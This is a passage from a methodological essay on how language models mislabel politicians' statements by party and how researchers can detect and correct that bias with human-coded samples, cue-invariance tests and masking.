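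Kotte tested only one political topic on one platform, used models far smaller than those many researchers use, and did not sort the tweets by party. But the larger models in the German study had a similar tendency. They labeled passages as "neither" more often than human coders did, and often missed positions that speakers expressed mildly or indirectly.

A model that misses guarded statements more often than blunt ones produces a partisan bias if one party speaks more bluntly than the other. Suppose that 60 percent of each party's statements about abortion oppose it. A model recognizes 90 percent of blunt opposition and 50 percent of guarded opposition, and labels the rest neutral. Four-fifths of party A's opposing statements are blunt, compared with one-fifth of party B's. The model's sensitivity is then 0.82 for party A and 0.58 for party B. If there are no false alarms, it labels 49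 percent of party A's statements and 35 percent of party B's as opposing abortion, so party B looks more moderate only because its opposition is more guarded.

A model could also err in the opposite direction. If it avoids strong labels because they seem offensive, it might soften the bluntest statements most, which would make party A look too moderate. Kotte did not examine which kinds of tweets the models got wrong. The German results support the idea that guarded statements are the ones models miss, but a researcher would need to check this for each model and topic.

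British debates contain many guarded statements of this kind. In *Framing Migration*, Ghafouri, McNeil and colleagues (2025) used language models to label what members of the UK parliament said about migrants. In 1968, one member argued that immigrants already in the country deserved a fair deal, and that the number of dependants joining them therefore had to be limited. Two models labeled the statement "mixed". The researchers then gave all the statements labeled "mixed" to a model, asked which policy the speaker ultimately favored, and did not allow "mixed" as an answer. The model labeled most of them "anti-solidarity".

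Labeling polite support for restrictions as "mixed" makes the politicians who express it look undecided. But removing the "mixed" label misrepresents speakers who really do hold both views. If one party hedges more than another, either choice can change the comparison between the parties.

### Errors against other parties

Other studies have found errors that disadvantage different parties. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers and models judged whether each of 5,000 comments on German parties' TikTok videos was hostile to immigrants. The table omits the FDP, which had only 78 comments in the sample.

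| Comments under videos of | Hostile according to crowd workers | According to GPT-5.2 | According to Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 24.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| AfD | 23.3% | 28.1% | 36.5% |
| SPD | 21.6% | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| The Left | 20.7% | 22.8% | 31.4% |
| Greens | 19.2% | 15.7% | 28.9% |

Crowd workers labeled comments under CDU/CSU videos as hostile about 5 percentage points more often than comments under Green videos. The difference was 16 points in GPT-5.2's labels and 13 in Qwen3.5's. GPT-5.2 overstated the difference more than Qwen3.5, even though it agreed with the crowd workers more often (83 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent).

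A better prompt reduced the errors but left most of the gap between parties. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall judgment, it labeled 40 percent of the comments as hostile, compared with the crowd workers' 23 percent. When they instead asked separately whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively, GPT-5.2's figure fell to 28 percent. But the figures for all parties fell by similar amounts, so the difference between the CDU/CSU and the Greens shrank only from 17 percentage points to 16.

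The models often mistook criticism of immigration policy for hostility to immigrants. An expert labeled 120 of the comments and disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29. In 26 of those cases, Qwen3.5 had found hostility where the expert had not. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that CDU/CSU videos often deal with migration policy. If so, their comment sections would contain more of the remarks that models misread. The comments came from TikTok users, not politicians, so these results don't show how the models would label the parties' own speeches.

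Voting records can be used to test models without relying on human coders. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) asked models to predict from speeches how members of the European Parliament had voted. The models predicted votes better for left-leaning and centrist groups than for others. Among the more extreme groups, they did better for the far right than for the far left.

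In a follow-up, *ParlAI Vote*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined why models mispredicted the votes of two right-wing groups. The models relied on certain words, taking "national sovereignty" as a sign of a vote against a proposal and "climate" as a sign of a vote in favor. They also took criticism of a proposal as a wish to improve it. That is often true of centrist and left-wing speakers, but right-wing speakers who call a proposal bureaucratic may want to reject it outright. When unsure, the models tended to predict a vote in favor. Recorded votes are free of coders' bias, but they are an imperfect check on labeling because a speech may not reveal how its speaker will vote.

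A model's apparent politics poorly predicts its errors. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, and most leaned left and libertarian on average. Yet in the German debates, an earlier Qwen model made the Left and the Greens look far more hostile to migrants than they were. Debevc and colleagues also told models to adopt political personas and then detect hate speech. The personas had only modest effects, smaller than the effects of model size or the group targeted, but the study did not measure errors by party.

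### Why a model cannot be equal in every way

A model with the same sensitivity and specificity for every party can still treat parties unequally by another standard. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and two parties each make 1,000 statements.

| | Party with 40% hostile statements | Party with 10% hostile statements |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile statements the model finds | 360 | 90 |
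| False alarms | 60 | 90 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Measured share | 42% | 18% |

If a newspaper published every statement that the model labeled hostile, about six in seven of the accusations against the more hostile party would be correct, but only half of those against the less hostile party. The model's error rates are the same for both parties, but the less hostile party makes more harmless statements that can be mislabeled and fewer hostile ones that can be labeled correctly.

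Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this conflict is unavoidable. She was studying tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, but her formula applies to any yes-or-no label:

1 − specificity = [true share ÷ (1 − true share)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

If two parties have the same precision and the same sensitivity but different true shares, their specificities must differ, except in trivial cases such as a model that makes no false alarms. In the example, raising precision for the less hostile party to 0.86 without changing sensitivity would require cutting the false-alarm rate for that party from 10 percent to 1.7 percent. The model would then wrongly flag a much smaller share of that party's harmless statements than of the other party's.

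Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, for models that output probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels. Such a model can meet three requirements at once only if it predicts perfectly or if the true share of hostile statements is the same for every party. The first is that its probabilities are accurate for each party, so that 70 percent of the statements given a 70 percent chance of being hostile are hostile. The second is that hostile statements receive the same average probability whichever party made them, and the third is that harmless statements do too.

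Accurate shares also conflict with equal error rates. A party's measured share is correct only if there are as many misses as false alarms. With a sensitivity of 0.9, this requires a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent for the party with 40 percent hostile statements, and 1.1 percent for the party with 10 percent. A researcher comparing parties therefore can't rely on equal error rates, but can accept unequal ones, measure them and correct the shares.

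### Correcting the shares with human-coded samples

The simplest correction is to solve the formula for the true share:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the opening example, it gives 30 percent for both parties if the researcher uses each party's own sensitivity and specificity. If the researcher instead uses the averages across the two parties, 0.883 for sensitivity and 0.907 for specificity, the corrected shares are 23.7 percent for party A and 36.3 percent for party B. The false gap then grows from 10 points to almost 13.

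Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), works for more kinds of analysis, including regressions. It has five steps:

1. The model labels every statement in the collection.
2. The researcher draws a random sample in which every statement has a known chance of selection, and human coders label it.
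3. A statistical model uses the human-coded sample to predict the human label from the language model's label and other information, such as the party or the decade. It makes each prediction without using that statement's own human label.
4. Every statement receives a corrected value. Outside the sample, this is the prediction. Inside the sample, it is the prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection.
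5. The researcher uses the corrected values in place of the labels to calculate shares, trends or regressions.

This calculation is the same as the one for ambiguous statements, with the predicted label as the guess. Suppose the prediction for a hostile statement is 0, and the statement has a one-in-ten chance of being sampled. Its corrected value is 10 if it is sampled and 0 if it is not. Neither value is right, but across repeated samples they average 1, the correct label. This average is correct however bad the prediction is, so poor predictions make the final estimate less precise but do not bias it.

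Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in an article of that name (2023), is simpler in the case of a share:

corrected share = model's share in the whole collection + average of (human label − model label) in the human-coded sample

If every statement is equally likely to be selected and the researcher uses the model's label as the prediction, the two methods give the same answer. Design-based supervised learning is more convenient when some statements are more likely to be selected than others, for example because the researcher deliberately samples more from small parties. Kostikova and colleagues cite a recent comparison in which design-based supervised learning was often less biased and more precise on text classification.

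Suppose parties A and B from the opening example each have a very large number of statements, with the same error rates as before. Human coders label a random sample of 200 statements from each party, and each sample happens to contain exactly the expected number of errors.

| | Party A | Party B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's share in the whole collection | 28% | 38% | 10 points |
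| Missed hostile statements in the sample | 12 | 2 | |
| False alarms in the sample | 8 | 18 | |
| Correction, in points | +2 | −8 | −10 |
| Corrected share | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Standard error, in points | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Standard error using only the human labels | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

For party A, the correction is (12 − 8) ÷ 200, or 2 percentage points. Its standard error depends on the variance of the difference between the human label and the model's label. That difference is 1 for 6 percent of statements, −1 for 4 percent and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. The standard error is √(0.0996 ÷ 200) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. For party B, the variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936, which also gives a standard error of 0.022. The standard error of the difference between the parties is √(0.0996 ÷ 200 + 0.0936 ÷ 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

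The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 points. The false ten-point gap is gone, but the researcher cannot rule out a real gap of 5 points in either direction. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 825 human-coded statements per party. The model's labels still save a lot of work, because human coding alone would require more than 400 statements per party, instead of 200, for the same precision. Design-based supervised learning would lower the standard error of the difference slightly, to about 2.9 points, because its third step estimates how much weight to give the model's label for each party.

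*Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends checking a model against 50 to 100 human-coded texts before using it on a whole collection. That is enough to detect errors as large as those for abortion, but too few for comparing parties. With 50 statements from each party in the example, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the researcher could easily miss that the ten-point gap was false.

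### How correction changed the German results

Kostikova and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on the 2,184 human-labeled passages. They hid about 80 percent of the labels, used the rest to correct the models' combined output, and compared the resulting trends by decade with those in the full set of human labels. They repeated this with 300 different samples.

Correction reduced the typical error in a decade's share from 7.7 to 4.2 points for the four broad labels. The correlation with the human trends rose only from 0.88 to 0.90, because the models had already captured most of the rises and falls but got the levels wrong. For the detailed labels, the typical error fell from 8.6 to 4.0 points and the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.76. Before correction, the models overstated solidarity based on shared belonging and understated solidarity based on need. In the corrected trends,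 need was the more common reason for solidarity, as in the human labels.

Correction did not reduce the error for every label. The error for "mixed" passages rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.9 points. Estimates for the rarest labels also varied a lot from sample to sample, because many samples contained few or no examples of them.

The researchers then used the full set of human labels to correct the labels for all 63,000 passages, which considerably changed the comparison between parties. The table shows the share of passages from 2009 to 2025 that expressed anti-solidarity.

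| Party | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 12.6% | 2.1% |
| Greens | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| SPD | 6.5% | 2.4% |
| FDP | 13.9% | 6.8% |
| CDU/CSU | 20.8% | 27.1% |
| AfD | 77.6% | 83.2% |

Correction widened the gap between the CDU/CSU and the Left from 8 points to 25. The changes match the errors in the human-coded passages, where the models had exaggerated anti-solidarity on the left. Leaving out Qwen, or using gpt-oss-120B alone, changed the corrected figures for the Left, the Greens and the FDP by less than one point.

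That agreement shows that the results depend little on the choice of model, but not that they are correct, because every version relied on the same human coders. Also, only 543 of the 19,759 passages from this period with a known party had a human label.

A further check supported the main historical finding. In the corrected estimates, anti-solidarity exceeded solidarity in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2025. In the human-coded passages from 2015 onward, the researchers judged 11.3 percent of the models' anti-solidarity labels to be clearly wrong. When they reduced the corrected anti-solidarity estimates by that proportion, solidarity exceeded anti-solidarity in only one of those four years, 2018.

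### What correction assumes

Correction depends above all on the human labels being right. It estimates the share that the coders would have found if they had labeled the whole collection, so any bias they have remains in the result. If the coders in the worked example wrongly labeled another 5 percent of party B's statements as hostile, its corrected share would be 35 percent instead of 30. Having the same coders label more statements would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this error. A politically mixed panel of coders therefore matters as much for correction as for measuring agreement.

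The human-coded texts must also be a random sample with known chances of selection. Hakimi and colleagues oversampled TikTok comments that a model had labeled hostile, which made up 40 percent of their 5,000-comment sample but 30 percent of the full collection. A comment labeled hostile had about a one-in-four chance of selection, and any other comment had about a one-in-six chance, so the raw percentages for the sample do not describe the full collection. A researcher could adjust for these chances because they are known, but could not do so if coders had picked comments that looked interesting.

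The sample must contain enough statements from each party, and the researcher must correct each party separately. In the worked example, the average correction across both parties is −3 points. Applying it to both would give 25 and 35 percent and leave the false gap unchanged. Fang and colleagues advise researchers who plan to compare subgroups to ensure in advance that the human-coded sample includes each one. The researcher must also use the same model, prompt and settings for the sample and the rest of the collection, or the errors in one will not match those in the other.

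Correction can remove false differences between parties, but it also makes estimates less certain, so it can hide real differences. Baumann and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). The uncorrected comparison between parties A and B would have looked much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.2 points for 100,000 statements per party, but the gap it showed did not exist.

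Correction also doesn't fix the labels on individual speeches. Even if the corrected estimate for the speaker's party were accurate, the model's output would still label the speech mocking the AfD's complaint about child benefits "anti-solidarity". A voter who looked up that politician would still get the wrong answer.

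## Whether the speaker's party should affect the label

In the German debates, models made different errors about different parties even though the researchers had removed the speakers' names and parties from the input. Many labelling runs leave this information in. Parliamentary transcripts often print the party beside the speaker's name, and manifestos mention their own party throughout. A party cue is any sign in the input of which party a statement comes from. A model has *cue invariance* if it gives the same words the same label whichever party the input names, and also when it names none:

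label(statement, party A) = label(statement, party B) = label(statement, no party)

If a cue-invariant model labels the nurses statement "not hostile" when a Green says it, the model must give the statement the same label when a far-right politician says it.

A model is cue-invariant if it labels a statement the same way whatever name is attached to it. This neither guarantees nor requires equal error rates across the different statements that parties actually make. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, could not use party names in the German test, but it still erred in opposite directions for the Left and the CDU/CSU.

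The opposite case can arise with the earlier model, which missed guarded opposition to abortion more often than blunt opposition and so had a sensitivity of 0.82 for the blunter party A and 0.58 for party B. Suppose the input names the party, and the model detects 80 percent of guarded opposition when the party is B but still only 50 percent when it is A. The model still detects 90 percent of blunt opposition, which makes up a fifth of party B's opposing statements, so its sensitivity for party B rises to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82. If there are no false alarms, the error rates are now equal, but the model labels some guarded sentences "opposed" when they are attributed to party B and "neutral" when they are attributed to party A.

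To test for cue invariance, researchers have the model label each statement several times, changing only the cue. The flip rate is the share of statements whose label changes, and the net shift is the change in how many statements get a particular label. If naming a party changes the label of 60 out of 1,000 statements to hostile and 60 others to not hostile, the flip rate is 12 percent and the net shift is zero. Some flips are random, so researchers also need repeat runs with the same cue. Like paired-prompt tests of generated answers, this test needs no reference labels.

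### Party names and human coders

Party names also influence how people label political statements. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer, political scientists at the University of Vienna, showed this in 2018 with 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian manifestos. They removed every party name and every reference to neighboring sentences, then randomly gave each statement one of four party names or none. For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could begin with "We Greens" or "We Social Democrats". Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive or negative about immigration, or neutral or unclear.

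The coders labeled statements more positively when they were attributed to the Greens and more negatively when they were attributed to the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). The names of the center-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the center-right People's Party (ÖVP) had no detectable effect.

### The same experiment with language models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each request started a fresh session, so a model could label every statement under all five conditions without any record of its earlier labels. The researchers repeated every request ten times at a temperature of 0 and used each model's most common label.

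The Greens' name raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the share of negative labels by 17.2 points. Among the centrist parties, the Social Democrats' name added 6.7 points to the positive share, and three of the four models labeled statements more negatively under the People's Party's name.

The table compares the models with the human coders, using regressions that account for differences among statements and among coders. A positive number means the name shifted labels toward "positive".

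| Party named | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 |
| SPÖ (center-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| ÖVP (center-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 |
| FPÖ (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 |

In an ordered logistic regression, the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more positive label by about 3 for the human coders and about 9 for the models. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the same comparison as a rise in the chance of a positive label of 22 percentage points for the human coders and 45.6 for the models. A simpler regression that ignores differences among statements gives 13.9 points for the models, but comparing that with the human figure of 22 would wrongly suggest that the models were less affected.

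Some of the difference between people and models may be statistical, because coefficients of this kind shrink when labels contain more random variation. Labels from ten people vary more than those from a model when each model label is the most common result of ten nearly identical runs. But random variation cannot explain why the centrist names affected only the models.

Party names had the most influence on statements that the models had labeled neutral when they saw no party. GPT-4o changed 18 percent of these labels to positive under the Social Democrats' name and none to negative. The human coders changed their neutral labels in both directions at similar rates. When a statement seemed negative without a party name, all four models almost always labeled it negative under the Freedom Party's name, while the human coders did so 80 percent of the time.

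When the researchers told the models not to take the party into account, the names still shifted the labels. The positive shift for the Greens and the Social Democrats was larger with this instruction than without it. Repeating the runs did not help either. The Llama models gave almost identical labels each time, with an alpha close to 1, but those labels still depended on the party.

The effect also depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the experiment with 200 statements from Austrian debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, and found no systematic difference between parties. Adding any party's name made GPT-3.5's labels more negative and GPT-4o's less negative. They argue that a party's name matters when the training data contain clear expectations about where that party stands. If so, testing a model on statements about road building might not reveal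 party bias on immigration.

### Swapped names in newer studies

Much stronger models have since replaced all four. Later studies cover more models and far more names, but most change the person a sentence is about rather than the speaker.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models judged the sentiment toward the politician in six languages. For each sentence, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels, which is 0 if every name gets the same label and highest if the labels are evenly spread. Entropy was above 0 for every combination of model and language. The models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left and center, and more negative labels to those of the right and far right. This pattern was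 stronger in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family.

Some news sentences may mean different things about different people. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) addressed this in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* by using artificial sentences whose wording alone determines the label. For example, a sentence reporting that financial disclosures revealed someone's undisclosed business ties describes a conflict of interest whoever the person is. They tested 16 models on 984 politicians and measured each name's effect in standard deviations of the scores that all the names received in the same sentence.

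Politicians from the center to the left scored 0.04 on average, and those on the right and far right −0.05. Some individual names had much larger effects: −0.87 for Donald Trump, +0.37 for Joe Biden and +0.55 for Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. The direction also varied by task. Far-right names scored slightly above the others when the models judged leadership, but lowest, at −0.13, when the models judged a politician's intentions, because the models tended to associate them with labels such as "populism". Names in the text could therefore bias a study of which parties use populist rhetoric.

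Training models to follow instructions reduced these effects, but larger models again showed larger effects. All 16 models have downloadable weights, so the results do not directly describe the leading closed models of 2026, though they are a reason not to assume that greater capability solves the problem.

Other experiments change the supposed author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements, with no author or one of nine stated authors. When no author was given, the models' average agreement was above 90 percent. Agreement fell for all four when the author was "a person from China". The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

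Identifying the speaker can lead a model to judge whether an opinion suits that speaker instead of judging the opinion itself. In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement in favor of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and at 0 when the author was "a person from China", reasoning that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. A model that labels political statements could make the same mistake with a conservative who praises immigration, although this experiment tested nationality rather than party.

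The most recent experiment does use party leaders. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts by Pedro Sánchez of Spain's Socialists, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the conservative People's Party and Santiago Abascal of the far-right Vox. They showed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b each post under all three names and with no name. The model simulated 791 invented readers and predicted whether each would support the post. On a scale from −1 to +1, adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered support by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. About two-thirds of the responses stayed the same.

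Real readers also respond to names, and the model had instructions to treat the attribution as part of the situation, so this is not an error in the way a changed label would be. The experiment does show that a name alone can shift a fairly recent model's judgment of identical text, in ways that correspond to the leaders' positions on the political spectrum.

### Party as evidence about meaning

A defender of party cues would say that cue invariance requires a model to ignore useful information. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." This is probably a promise of help if the speaker's party wants better housing for refugees, but probably a threat if the party campaigns for deportations. A coder who ignores the speaker will misread one of these statements.

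Probability theory supports this argument. The odds that a statement is hostile, given its words and its speaker's party, are:

odds = odds for the party's statements in general × (frequency of such words in its hostile statements ÷ frequency in its other statements)

Suppose that 60 percent of one party's statements on a subject and 40 percent of another's are hostile. Before considering a statement's wording, the odds that it is hostile are 1.5 for the first party and 0.67 for the second. If the wording is 50 times as common in hostile statements as in others, the probability of hostility rises to 99 percent for the first party and 97 percent for the second, so knowing the party makes little difference. If the wording is equally common in both kinds of statement, the probabilities stay at 60 and 40 percent, and the estimate depends entirely on the party.

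A coder who uses the party as a reasonable cue, rather than out of prejudice, lets it influence unclear statements and almost never clear ones. The Austrian results partly fit this, since neutral labels were the most likely to change. But the OpenAI models were also more likely than human coders to turn a positive label into a neutral one when a statement carried the Freedom Party's name. And names still influenced the models in the artificial sentences of Elbouanani and colleagues, where a name could not clarify anything. Some of the effect is therefore hard to defend as interpretation.

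The defense also requires the model's expectations to be correct and up to date. Yeste and colleagues compared their invented readers' ranking of the three leaders with the rankings in 48 monthly Spanish surveys. Among right-wing respondents, the rankings matched in every survey up to December 2024 but in only 4 of the 20 after that, as Abascal gained on Feijóo. The model's training data ended in June 2024. If a party changes its position on immigration after a model is trained, the model could label its statements based on the old position, and the vaguer the new statements, the more the party's old reputation would affect the label.

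Chatterjee raises a similar concern about tone and ideology in news articles. Models that have learned a strong link between the two from a polarized period may misclassify articles once the topic becomes less divisive.

### Why party-based labels cannot measure party differences

Even correct expectations about parties distort comparisons between them. Suppose two parties each make 100 statements so vague that the words give no clue to whether they are hostile. In fact, 60 of party A's statements are hostile and 40 of party B's are. A labeller that uses the party cue makes the best guess for each statement by labelling all of party A's "hostile" and all of party B's "not hostile". A labeller that ignores the cue can only guess at random.

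| | Party A: hostile | Party B: hostile | Gap | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 60 | 40 | 20 points | |
| Follows the party cue | 100 | 0 | 100 points | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 50 | 50 | 0 points | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Following the party cue raises accuracy from 50 to 60 percent but makes the gap between the parties on vague statements five times too large. The errors also show an extreme partisan asymmetry, because every mistake about party A is a false alarm and every mistake about party B is a miss. If vague statements make up a tenth of what each party says, they should add 2 points to the overall gap between the parties, but they add 10 when the labels follow the cue.

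The coin toss is also wrong, because it hides a real difference of 20 points between the parties. Removing the party cue therefore replaces an exaggerated gap with one that is too small. Which error is worse depends on the study, but the understated gap at least doesn't come from the labeller's opinion of the parties.

Using probabilities instead of forced labels doesn't help a researcher measure the difference between the parties if the probabilities come from the labeller's prior beliefs. If the labeller gives each of party A's statements a 60 percent chance of being hostile and each of party B's a 40 percent chance, the averages are exactly right, but they aren't based on the 200 statements. If both parties had since changed to 50 percent, the labeller would still give 60 and 40.

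This circularity can arise whenever a model supplies both the political categories and the measurements. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses language models to judge the neutrality of encyclopedia articles about politicians, but it takes the politicians' ideologies from an expert survey of parties, because ideology scores from language models would have let the models' own biases help define the groups being compared.

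Correcting the shares with human-coded samples cannot remove a bias that the coders also have. If the coders saw the party names and followed them, they would agree with the cue-following labeller on every statement, so the correction would be zero and the 100-point gap would remain. Hiding the party from the model therefore helps little if the coders can see it.

When nobody can label a statement without knowing the speaker's party, reporting the range proposed by Nakamura and colleagues is more honest than choosing any single label. All 200 statements here would count as ambiguous, and the researcher would report that these texts alone do not show which party is more hostile.

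### What masking removes

The natural remedy is to mask the names of parties and politicians by deleting them or replacing them with placeholders. This works better than telling a model to ignore them. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced real politicians with invented people of the same gender, age and country, the models' labels became much more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The models still rated women's names a little higher and Russian and other non-Western names a little lower. A neutral placeholder such as "the speaker" would avoid that problem.

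Masking can also remove information needed to choose the right label. For example, a reader can't tell whether "They are a cult" is left-wing or right-wing without knowing who "they" are. In *How Stable are LLM Bias Judgments?*, Maab, Hassan and Haider replaced the people and groups mentioned in US news sentences with pronouns or vague descriptions. One small model, Qwen-14B, changed its judgment of whether a sentence was left-wing, right-wing or centrist in about 25 percent of cases. It changed its judgment of whether the sentence was biased in only 4 percent, but this is weak evidence of stability because it called almost every sentence biased with or without names. Replacing the main person or group with a pronoun lowered the accuracy of the political label by 3 to 5 points for three of the four models tested.

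The people a statement is about need different treatment from the speaker. A researcher can usually delete the speaker's name and party without changing the statement's content, but deleting the target of an attack can make a stance label meaningless.

Hiding the speaker's name often doesn't hide the party. Törnberg's GPT-4 identified US politicians' parties from a single tweet 93 percent of the time. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found that a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 64 percent of the time. But its internal calculations contained far more information about party than its answers did. Tam trained a simple classifier on the numbers the model computes while processing a tweet. Given one random tweet from each party, the classifier could tell which was which about 94 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that the model uses this information when it labels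 a statement for hostility, but the information could influence the label.

The Spanish study shows how hard it is to mask posts thoroughly. Yeste and colleagues replaced the leaders' names, nicknames such as "sanchismo", party names, user accounts and 54 party slogans. They kept the names of other politicians because many posts about corruption would make no sense without them. A keyword search still found that 46 percent of the posts were implausible under at least one of the three names, usually because the writer spoke for the government or attacked it. The true figure is higher, because Sánchez also spoke for the government in most of his posts that the search missed, for example by announcing what "we" would spend.

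Dropping all the revealing posts would have been worse. It would have left only 7 of Abascal's posts on household costs and 26 of Feijóo's 127 posts on corruption. The remaining sample would also have overrepresented posts in which politicians sound least like their own party.

With names masked, Abascal's posts received an average support of −0.35, compared with 0.28 for Feijóo's and 0.47 for Sánchez's. These differences are larger than the effect of any name. The model may have recognized the author from the style, or the invented readers may have disliked what the posts proposed. Further masking could not separate these explanations, because a party's positions are among the strongest clues to its identity and are also what the researcher wants to measure.

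A language model can also infer a party from the topic. *Media Bias Detector*, a 2025 project that labels US news coverage, reports that its model associated climate change and women's health care with the Democrats, and immigration and crime with the Republicans, whatever the article argued. Such a model could therefore label an article calling for more immigration as Republican, even with every name removed.

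Attaching false names to statements can show how much a model relies on the speaker's name, but the results are harder to interpret when the name contradicts the text. In the Spanish experiment, support fell by 0.07 to 0.09 when posts carried the true author's name and by 0.15 to 0.23 when they carried an implausible one. The groups contained different posts, so the comparison is rough, but some of the larger drop may be a reaction to the contradiction, such as a prime minister appearing to attack his own government. A fairer test would use statements that any of the parties could plausibly have made.

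### Irony and coded language

Ignoring the speaker's party is hardest to defend when the speaker is being sarcastic. In the German debates, a model labeled "What an injustice!" as anti-solidarity when the speaker was mocking the AfD's complaint about child benefits. Knowing that the speaker belonged to a party that defends such payments would have made the sarcasm easier to detect. But it would mislead the model in the rare cases where a member of that party complained sincerely, and a study of disagreement within parties would be looking for those cases.

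Surrounding text is more helpful than the party name. The preceding sentences may show whose argument the speaker is repeating, and a record of interruptions may show who laughed. Unlike a party's reputation, this context is specific to the statement. The experiments with party names used mostly self-contained statements, so they do not show how often the wider speech would have made the name unnecessary. A researcher could test this by labelling ironic passages in four ways: alone, with the masked surrounding speech, with that speech and the true party, and with that speech and a false party. If adding the masked speech corrects most of the errors, there is no need to reveal the party.

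Dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most listeners but carry a hostile message for some, are harder to label. For example, "protecting our neighborhoods" might be code among one party's supporters for keeping immigrants out, while a mayor from another party uses it to talk about flooding. If the passage has no other clues, a cue-invariant model, which ignores the speaker's party, has to give both uses the same label. It will either wrongly label the mayor's remark as hostile or miss the hostile message in the other use.

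Using two separate labels avoids some of the difficulty. The first records whether a statement contains the phrase, which should not depend on the speaker. The second records whether the speaker meant the phrase as a code, and evidence from outside the statement can legitimately inform that judgment. The speaker's earlier remarks are stronger evidence than party membership because they can distinguish a politician who uses the code from a colleague who does not. With the first label, a researcher can compare how often each party uses the phrase without assuming which party means harm by it.

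## Results that depend on the prompt or the model

Researchers who hide the speakers' parties and check the errors for each party still have to choose one model and one prompt from many equally sensible options. A finding about parties is *stable* if every reasonable choice of model and prompt leads to it. If one sensible prompt makes party A look more hostile to immigration and another makes party B look more hostile, the result depends on the prompt's wording as well as on what the politicians said.

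A finding can stay the same even when many labels change, or change when only a few labels do. Suppose a researcher uses three different prompts to label 10,000 statements from each of two parties.

| | Party A: hostile | Party B: hostile | Gap (A − B) | Labels that differ from prompt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 21% | 19% | +2 points | |
| Prompt 2 | 21% | 23% | −2 points | 2% |
| Prompt 3 | 31% | 29% | +2 points | 10% |

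Prompt 2 changes only 400 labels, but all of them are on party B's statements, so the finding reverses. Prompt 3 changes 2,000 labels, half from each party, and the gap stays the same. With this many statements, all three gaps are statistically significant, so a significance test would not show that the finding depends on the prompt.

A finding that stays the same when the model changes can still be wrong, because different models can make the same mistake. In the German debates, several models often did.

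### Repeated runs, new wording and new models

The same prompt can produce different labels on different runs. A language model writes a label, like any other text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and many systems then pick at random among the likelier ones. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness but not all. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, explain that the way graphics chips divide up and round their calculations can shift the probabilities slightly. This shift can change the label only for borderline texts, where two labels are almost equally likely.

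Rewording the prompt can change the probabilities further, because they depend on every word of the input. A researcher may overlook that "is critical of immigration", unlike "argues for admitting fewer immigrants", could cover the nurses statement, which criticizes how the government handles immigration.

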